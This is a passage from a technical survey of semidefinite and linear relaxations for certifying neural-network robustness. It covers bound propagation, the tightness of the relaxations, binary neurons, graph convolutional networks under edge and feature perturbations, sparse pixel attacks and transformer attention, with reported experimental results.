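The uncapped relaxation of the graph program imposes the same kind of condition on each of its products, but the condition does not make that relaxation tighter. It helps here because the ℓ₂ budget limits the entries U and V.

Suppose the clean input is zero and has n coordinates. The budget then requires all the entries U and V together to add up to at most ρ². Since |x| = u + v, and the entry for (u + v)² is U + V, each |xᵢ| is at most √(Uᵢ + Vᵢ). By Cauchy–Schwarz,

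|x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ √n · ρ.

A verifier that first replaces the ball with the smallest box around it uses only the constraint that each |xᵢ| is at most ρ, so its limit on the sum is nρ, which is √n times the limit for the ball. This gap matters for ReLU units because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2.

Chiu and colleagues use this idea to improve bound propagation, in which verifiers such as the CROWN family pass linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. They keep the slope of each linear bound and use the dual of the semidefinite relaxation to compute a better constant term. The dual has a formula with one adjustable parameter per layer, so the verifier does not have to solve a semidefinite program.

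They compared methods on 200 images per network, after training all the networks to limit how strongly a change in the input can affect the output:

| Method | Small MNIST network | Large CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from attacks | 54% | 72.5% |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% (0.3 hours) | too slow to run |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 seconds) | 63.5% (73 seconds) |
| Tight linear relaxation | 9% (75 seconds) | too slow to run |
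| α-CROWN, without branch and bound | 1.5% (1.2 seconds) | 2.5% (47 seconds) |

On the small network, the full semidefinite relaxation certified nearly every image that could still be robust. SDP-CROWN lost much of this accuracy. Three bound-propagation methods with branch and bound did better than SDP-CROWN, certifying 36% to 41% of images in about three to five minutes per image. On the large network, which has about 65,000 neurons, those three methods certified at most 6%.

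### One layer or several

High certification rates do not show that a relaxation is exact. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies when the relaxed optimum is a real attack, which requires the solution matrix to have rank one. His adversary looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. To understand what makes the relaxation loose, Zhang modifies this problem slightly so that the adversary must bring the outputs of the last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

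For a single ReLU unit with target 1 and an initial input x̂ ≤ 0, Zhang's theorem implies that the relaxation is loose exactly when

1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1.

When x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.75, the output must be at least 0.25, so the real adversary has to move the input from −1 to 0.25, a distance of 1.25. The relaxed adversary moves it only to −0.125 but assigns its square the value 0.5625, though the true square is about 0.016. The relaxation then permits an output of about 0.29 from a negative input. Inflating the square adds to the measured distance, but the total is about 1.15, still less than 1.25. At ρ = 0.4, inflating the square no longer reduces the total distance, and the relaxation is exact.

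Zhang extends the result to a whole hidden layer under what he describes as mild assumptions. The relaxation is exact if the clean input already meets the target. It is also exact if every target output is positive, the weighted sums at the clean input are not too far from the target, and ρ is less than ẑ/(2(1 + κ)), where ẑ is the smallest target output and κ depends on the weights. Since κ is at least 1, this requires ρ to be less than a quarter of ẑ. The formula for κ requires WWᵀ to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more units than inputs.

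These conditions do not cover ordinary certification. The original problem is the limit of the modified one as ρ grows to infinity and the target moves away with it. Zhang finds that the relaxation of the original problem is often loose.

With several hidden layers, the relaxation is usually loose even for the modified problem. Zhang explains this with a network that applies ReLU twice. The second ReLU doesn't change the network's output, because the first output is never negative, but it loosens the relaxation. For an input x between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows the first output to be as high as 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0, and the second to reach about 0.65. Using the first unit's range of 0 to 1 to cap its square lowers the second value to about 0.60. The linear relaxation stays at 0.5, because it is exact for a ReLU with no negative inputs.

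In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network, the relaxation of the modified problem was exact in all tests with one layer and in none with two or more. The relaxation can still certify deep networks even when it is not exact, as PGD-NN shows, because a certificate requires only a bound with the correct sign.

### Binary neurons

A binary neuron outputs 1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted sum. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, write its output y and sum t as

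y² = 1 and yt ≥ 0.

For a binary network, the semidefinite relaxation fixes every hidden unit's square at 1, as in Max-Cut. Yet Yang and colleagues prove that, for any such network with at least two hidden layers, the linear relaxation gives a strictly better bound than this semidefinite one for some linear objective.

The semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the linear one even for a single neuron with two binary inputs and weights of 1. If both inputs are 1, then t = 2 and the true output is 1. The semidefinite relaxation turns yt ≥ 0 into 2y ≥ 0, so it allows y = 0 even though the matrix entry for y² is 1. The linear relaxation requires y ≥ t − 1, which gives the correct output. Fixing the diagonal limits how far the matrix entry for a product can differ from the actual product, but it doesn't force the output to be 1 or −1.

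Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying more constraints together, as RLT does. Suppose a neuron has n inputs with weights of 1 or −1 and no constant term, so that t lies between −n and n. Both of these products are nonnegative for a real neuron:

- (y − 1)t ≥ 0, which gives yt − t ≥ 0;
- (y + 1)(n − t) ≥ 0, which gives ny + n − yt − t ≥ 0.

Adding these two products cancels the yt term and leaves y ≥ 2t/n − 1, which is the linear relaxation's lower limit on y. Two similar products give its upper limit. Yang and colleagues prove that with all four products, the semidefinite bound is never worse than the linear one for a linear objective.

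They tested two MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons each. About 34% of the weights in the first network and 19% in the second are zero. The table shows how many of 100 images each method certified. The perturbation is in grey levels, of which a pixel has 256, and the exact solver had ten minutes per image:

| Network | Largest change | Linear | Semidefinite | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
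| First | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| First | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 |
| First | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Second | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 |

The semidefinite relaxation also gave tighter bounds on the first network, closing an average of 21% to 53% of the distance between the linear bound and the best result from random sampling, with the largest share at the largest perturbation. The exact solver certified more images in every row, so the semidefinite relaxation's main advantage over it was speed on the harder problems. For changes of up to 1.5 grey levels, the semidefinite relaxation took an average of 38 seconds per image, compared with 428 for the exact solver. The linear relaxation never took more than a tenth of a second.

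### Common features of the successful cases

All these relaxations limit the squares. The relaxation for ReLU networks caps the pixels and uses an equation to extend those caps to the hidden units. An ℓ₂ budget limits the sum of the squares, and binary neurons fix each square at 1.

The semidefinite relaxation can be tighter than linear relaxations only if the squared variables are bounded, but bounding them is not always enough. In the networks where it is tighter, many units also depend on the same inputs, so a bound on one input's square restricts many products at once. The graph program has no such overlap. Even when units share inputs, the semidefinite relaxation may be looser than a linear one on individual units unless it includes the linear inequalities.

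### The cost of a tighter bound

For a network with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, the matrix has 1,285 rows and 826,255 distinct entries. A verifier may have to solve a program of this size for each of the nine other digits, and each takes about 35 minutes on Maleki and Adibi's six-core machine. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

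Large semidefinite programs can also fail numerically. In one of Maleki and Adibi's MNIST tests, the linear relaxation certified 14% of images and the semidefinite one 22%, but running both in sequence certified 36%. The semidefinite solver had failed to converge on some images that the linear relaxation could certify.

Running the faster method first also saves time, because a certificate from any sound verifier is enough. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues do this separately for each rival class, trying the linear relaxation, then the second-order cone relaxation, and using the semidefinite one only if both fail. Their fastest version also drops some of the less useful semidefinite constraints. On Grad-NN, it certified the same 86.15% of images as the full semidefinite relaxation and cut the average time per image from 329 minutes to 45.

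## Other discrete perturbations and whether the same failure arises

The global budget has no effect in the semidefinite relaxation of the PageRank program because it is linked to the damage only through products and nothing limits the squares. Other discrete threat models may share both, one or neither of these features. The recent work on text solves a semidefinite relaxation, but the methods below for graphs and changed pixels do not, so the statements here about what one would do in those cases follow from the programs themselves.

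### Flipped node features

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, let an adversary flip binary features, such as the record of which words a paper contains. The adversary may make at most q flips at each node and Q in total. The model is a graph convolutional network (GCN), in which each layer computes

new values = ReLU(Â × old values × W + b).

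W and b hold learned numbers, and the message-passing matrix Â holds the weight that each node gives to each of its neighbours.

When only features are perturbed, the edges stay fixed, so Â is constant and the first layer's weighted sums are linear in the features. The budget is also linear, because a feature x that starts at 0 adds x to the number of flips, one that starts at 1 adds 1 − x, and the total must be at most Q. The same variable sets the feature's value and counts toward the budget, so the program needs no counters or products to connect the two. Its only quadratic terms come from the ReLU condition z² = zs, which contains a square, and a relaxation can add x² = x for every feature.

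Zügner and Günnemann let each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and replace each ReLU with linear inequalities. They prove that the resulting linear program has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1, so the adversary gains nothing from fractional flips. Training against the bound raised robustness by up to a factor of four.

A semidefinite relaxation would suit this budget if it included the caps. Let dᵢ be 1 if the adversary flips feature i and 0 otherwise. Then dᵢ² = dᵢ, so allowing at most Q flips also limits the sum of the squares to Q, like the ℓ₂ budgets for images.

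Even with caps, the budget can be loose. Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 1) and all five features start at 0. The caps allow the entry for (x₁ + … + x₅)² to reach 5Q, and the bound on the output is then (Q − 1 + √(3Q + 1))/2:

| Flips allowed | True largest output | Semidefinite bound with capped features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.58 |
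| 4 | 3 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

With a budget of two, the relaxed features behave like a mixture in which the adversary flips all five features 40% of the time and none otherwise. That averages two flips, but flipping all five exceeds the budget. Multiplying the budget constraint by the sum of the features gives a constraint that excludes this mixture, because it limits the entry for (x₁ + … + x₅)² to the budget Q times the sum. Adding it restores the exact answer of 1 at a budget of two. The linear relaxation is exact for this unit at every budget, provided the verifier uses the budget to compute the range of the weighted sum.

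### Edge changes in graph convolutional networks

If the adversary changes edges instead, Â varies. The weight between two connected nodes with dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours is 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), so removing one edge also changes the weights on the remaining edges at both ends. *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) assumes that an attacker may already have inserted edges into the observed graph, and examines whether removing at most q edges per node and Q in total would change the prediction.

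The weights are not a convex function of the edges, so letting each edge take a value between 0 and 1 would not make the problem convex. Zügner and Günnemann therefore optimize the weight matrix Â directly, and use the budgets to bound its individual entries, its rows and the matrix as a whole. For example, two connected nodes with three neighbours each have a weight of 1/4 between them. If each node can lose one edge, that weight can rise to 1/3, or drop to 0 if the edge between them is removed.

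In a two-layer network, the margin at node t is a weighted sum of products Âₜⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is a value the first layer computes at node j. The two factors are different variables, so the products contain no squares. If linear inequalities replace the ReLUs, the whole program has no squared terms, and the zero-diagonal theorem of Kimizuka and colleagues applies. An uncapped semidefinite relaxation would do worse here than on the PageRank program, because the products appear in the objective and the bound on the margin would be minus infinity. Both factors have known ranges, so a verifier could cap their squares.

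RLT gives a finite bound, but Zügner and Günnemann reject it as too loose. The four RLT inequalities for a product use only the separate range of each factor. The factors are jointly constrained, because the value hⱼ depends on Â, so the inequalities can combine extreme values that no single graph produces.

A problem with two variables shows the effect. Let x and z lie between 0 and 1 with x + z ≤ 1, and maximize xz. The true maximum is 1/4, at x = z = 1/2. RLT requires only that the product be at most x and at most z, which gives 1/2. Multiplying the joint constraint by x adds the inequality

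product ≤ x − (entry for x²),

but this doesn't help RLT, which allows the entry for x² to be 0 when x = 1/2. The semidefinite constraint requires that entry to be at least x², so the product is at most x − x², which never exceeds 1/4. Capping the squares without multiplying the joint constraint still gives 1/2. The exact answer here needs both techniques.

Zügner and Günnemann used branch and bound instead. Their method divides the range of a variable, solves a linear program on each part, and repeats. In the two-variable problem, splitting the range of x at 1/2 lowers the RLT bound from 1/2 to 1/3, because the inequalities are tighter on narrower ranges. Reaching the exact optimum can take infinitely many steps, but certification depends only on its sign. The search stops with a certificate once the lower bound on the margin is positive. It stops without a decision once the upper bound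 is negative, because the ReLUs and the set of matrices are still relaxed, so the solution may not match any real graph.

On Cora-ML, about 80% of the searches stopped within 50 iterations. The method certified many more nodes than a linear relaxation did. In the experiments, changing a single edge altered the predictions for up to 11% of nodes.

### Edge changes in graph classification

Some models assign one class to a whole graph, such as a protein. In 2020, Jin, Shi and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, certified GCNs of this kind with one hidden layer. Each node averages its own features with its neighbours', so the average mᵢ satisfies

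(dᵢ + 1)mᵢ = own features + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × (features of j).

The number of neighbours dᵢ is the sum of the entries Aᵢⱼ, so the left side contains products of edge variables and averages, but again no squares. A relaxation could add the constraint Aᵢⱼ² = Aᵢⱼ and an upper bound on the square of each average.

Jin and colleagues avoid relaxing these products. If edges are directed, the average at a node depends only on that node's own row of A, and the margin is a sum over nodes. For each node, the verifier computes the most damage that 0, 1, 2 or more changes can do there. Dynamic programming then allocates the global budget by adding one node at a time and recording the largest total damage for each number of changes used so far.

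Suppose one change at node 1 lowers the margin by 0.1 and two lower it by 0.5, while at node 2 one change lowers it by 0.3 and two by 0.4. With a budget of two changes, an adversary who always takes the largest immediate gain starts at node 2 and lowers the margin by 0.4 in total. Dynamic programming finds the better attack, which makes both changes at node 1. A global budget is easy to handle here because, unlike in PageRank, a change at one node doesn't alter the effect of a change at another.

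The difficulty returns for undirected graphs because each edge appears in two rows. Jin and colleagues know of no exact polynomial-time method for this case. They relax only the symmetry of the graph, letting the two rows disagree but penalizing each disagreement, and adjust the penalties to make the lower bound as high as possible. For any penalties, dynamic programming still enforces both budgets exactly, so neither can become vacuous.

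For ReLU networks they also minimize a convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the original. They measured tightness by attacking the same graphs. On Enzymes, a set of 600 protein graphs, the share of graphs neither certified nor successfully attacked was almost zero without ReLUs and below 20% with them.

Jin and colleagues dismiss semidefinite relaxations in one sentence, saying their bounds are often loose and citing two papers by Raghunathan and colleagues. But one of those papers reports tighter bounds than a linear relaxation gives, and Jin and colleagues included no semidefinite method in their own comparison. Their remark is therefore weak evidence about how such a relaxation would perform on graphs.

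### Certifying many nodes at once

Certifying nodes one by one lets the adversary choose a different perturbed graph for each node, but a real adversary has to attack all the nodes with the same graph. *Collective Robustness Certificates* uses this to count how many predictions are guaranteed to stay the same under any single attack.

The method starts from an ordinary certificate for each node n, which gives the smallest number of changes pₙ that it cannot rule out as an attack. Let bₘ be the number of changes at node m, and let tₙ be 1 if the attack might succeed against node n. Changes matter to node n only if they fall in its receptive field, the part of the graph that can influence its prediction. This gives the condition

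pₙtₙ ≤ (sum of bₘ over the receptive field of n),

with the budget as a limit on the sum of all the bₘ. Every line is linear, so there are no products to relax. The only relaxation lets tₙ take fractional values, which turns a mixed-integer program into a linear one.

Suppose ten nodes have separate receptive fields, overturning each node's prediction takes four changes, and an attacker can make ten changes in total. Certifying the nodes separately gives zero robust predictions, because ten changes are enough to overturn any one of them. But a single attack can overturn at most two, so at least eight survive. The linear relaxation allows 10/4 = 2.5 overturned predictions and guarantees that at least 7.5 survive, which means eight, since the count must be a whole number. On Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

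The threat model can also limit how many nodes the adversary controls, which could have reproduced the PageRank failure. Let sₘ be 1 if the adversary controls node m and 0 otherwise. Changes at uncontrolled nodes must be zero, so bₘ(1 − sₘ) = 0, and a budget limits the sum of the sₘ. The five-edge example has the same structure, and an uncapped semidefinite relaxation would let the adversary change every node without controlling any. But the paper expresses all its limits as linear constraints. One that works here is bₘ ≤ r·sₘ, where r is the local budget. This is the RLT inequality for the product.

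### A few changed pixels

An adversary who may change only a few pixels of an image, but each by any amount, also has a discrete budget. Let dᵢ be the change at pixel i, and let βᵢ be a binary variable that equals 1 when the pixel counts toward the budget. The conditions dᵢ(1 − βᵢ) = 0 force βᵢ to be 1 wherever a pixel changes. Without them, the adversary could change every pixel without using any of the budget. A semidefinite relaxation would need bounds on both dᵢ and βᵢ to enforce the budget. Bounds on pixel values alone, which are enough for the usual image certificates, would not enforce it.

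*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies such networks exactly without switches. It first computes a linear lower bound on the margin, which is easy to minimize over all images with at most ε changed pixels. The method finds the most that each pixel can reduce the bound, sorts these reductions and adds up the ε largest. If the largest reductions are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, changing two pixels can reduce the bound by at most 0.8.

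This step enforces the budget exactly, but the linear bound can be loose. With five changes to an image of 28 × 28 pixels, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of changed pixels. Deng and colleagues divide these sets into overlapping groups, each of which requires some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen region. If the bound certifies a group, all the attacks in it fail. Otherwise the method splits the group. If a case is still undecided when all five locations are fixed, the method sends it to a mixed-integer solver.

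At a budget of five pixels, the method verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional networks, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. It took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional networks.

### Word substitutions and attention

Language models add another product through attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens (words or parts of words). An attention head compares a query from one position with a key from each token to get a score sⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights aⱼ that are proportional to e raised to the power sⱼ and add up to 1. The head outputs the average of the tokens' values, weighted by aⱼ. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies how far an adversary can push one such output,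 measured along a fixed direction.

If each token has an explicit list of substitutes, the worst case is easy to compute. Suppose first that the query stays fixed, and let hⱼ be the value of token j along the chosen direction. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on one token, so the verifier can pick the best substitute for each token separately. Repeating the test with different values of λ finds the largest possible output to any desired accuracy. If the query token also has substitutes, the verifier repeats the procedure for each of them. With ten candidates for each of eleven tokens, there are 10¹¹ inputs, but for each of the ten possible query tokens, a test examines only about a hundred candidates.

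The same argument works with a budget on the number of replaced tokens. For each λ, the verifier computes how much the best substitute for each token would add to the sum, then keeps only the largest gains, up to the budget. This requires no switches or products. This exact method applies to a single head that reads the substituted tokens directly. Deeper in a model, a head's inputs depend on all the earlier tokens together, so the terms no longer separate.

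The discrete problem is easy, but certification becomes hard if the tokens vary in continuous boxes and the query varies too, because a score is then a sum of products of query and key coordinates. Ataei proves that certification is NP-hard with only two tokens, by encoding Max-Cut in the score. Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range once the score can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2.

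Ataei's relaxation for the hard case is semidefinite. Its list of variables contains the changes to the tokens, u, and the attention weights, a. The lifted matrix has entries for products of query and key changes, which determine the scores, and for products of weights and changes, which determine the output. These products appear in the objective, so free squares would be as harmful as in Anstreicher's example. The relaxation caps every square:

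- for a change between −ω and ω, the entry for u² is at most ω²;
- for changes in a ball of radius ρ, the entries for the squares add up to at most ρ²;
- for a weight between l and h, the entry for a² is at most (l + h)a − lh.

The last is the RLT cap on a weight's square. Further constraints limit the products directly. With a ball, for example, the entries for a weight times its token's changes form a vector of length at most ρ times the weight. For the softmax, the relaxation uses an exact lower limit on each weight and a straight line as the upper limit.

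A weaker cap also keeps the bound finite. Since every weight lies between 0 and 1, the entry for a² is at most a. But Ataei found that the error with this cap shrinks only in proportion to ρ, rather than ρ² as with the tighter one. Anstreicher's formula explains the difference. For a weight of 0.5 that can range from 0.45 to 0.55, the true square is 0.25, the tight cap is 0.2525 and the weak cap is 0.5. The product of the weight and a change can then be wrong by up to 0.05ρ under the tight cap and 0.5ρ under the weak one. As ρ shrinks, the weight's range also narrows, which lowers the factor of 0.05 but not the factor of 0.5.

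On GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the certificate was tighter than the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. It was also slow, taking a median of 22 seconds with a varying query for a head with five input tokens and 382 seconds for one with thirteen. In an early run on artificial heads, the solver's answer fell slightly below a known feasible value on 230 of 60,154 semidefinite programs, which could have led to false certificates. Ataei therefore uses the dual solution to compute a separate bound that remains valid when the solver is inaccurate.

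### Exact verifiers for graph networks

For small budgets on ordinary graph networks, a verifier may not need to rely on a relaxation for its final answer. GNNev, by Liu and colleagues, gives every fragile edge a 0/1 variable and multiplies it by the neighbour's value to get the message along that edge. If a node averages its neighbours, the program also contains the number of neighbours times the average. These are products of different variables, as in the GCN certificates, but GNNev passes them to the solver Gurobi as exact constraints. Gurobi relaxes them during its search and keeps branching until the answer is definite.

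GNNev also saves work by starting from the last layer. It allows that layer's inputs to take any values within computed ranges. If no attack exists even in this enlarged problem, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and repeats the check. Many proofs therefore never involve the much larger set of nodes several steps away.

Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks on a single processor core. With sum aggregation and up to two edge deletions, GNNev solved every task on Cora within 40 seconds and every task on Citeseer within 120. It also solved five Citeseer tasks on which an earlier mixed-integer verifier, from *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024), timed out at 300 seconds. Graph classification was harder to verify because the prediction depends on every node. Networks that take the maximum over neighbours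 became slower to verify at perturbation budgets of five or more.

RobLight, the search-based verifier by Lu and colleagues, handles only edge changes, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms GNNev. Lu and colleagues say that earlier exact tools were limited to very small networks, with about three layers, and note that the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network. GNNV, a verifier from *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), handles changes to node and edge features, but the paper leaves changes to the graph's structure for future work.

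Relaxations are still necessary when the adversary can add edges freely. Cora-ML could have almost nine million edges, and Liu and colleagues allowed additions only from a small sample of the missing ones. These verifiers also can't handle the PageRank model, because they rely on a fixed number of layers to confine the relevant edges to a few steps around the target, and a random walk can reach the whole graph. Relaxations are also better suited to training against a certificate, which needs a new bound after every update, because a search that takes minutes per node is too slow.
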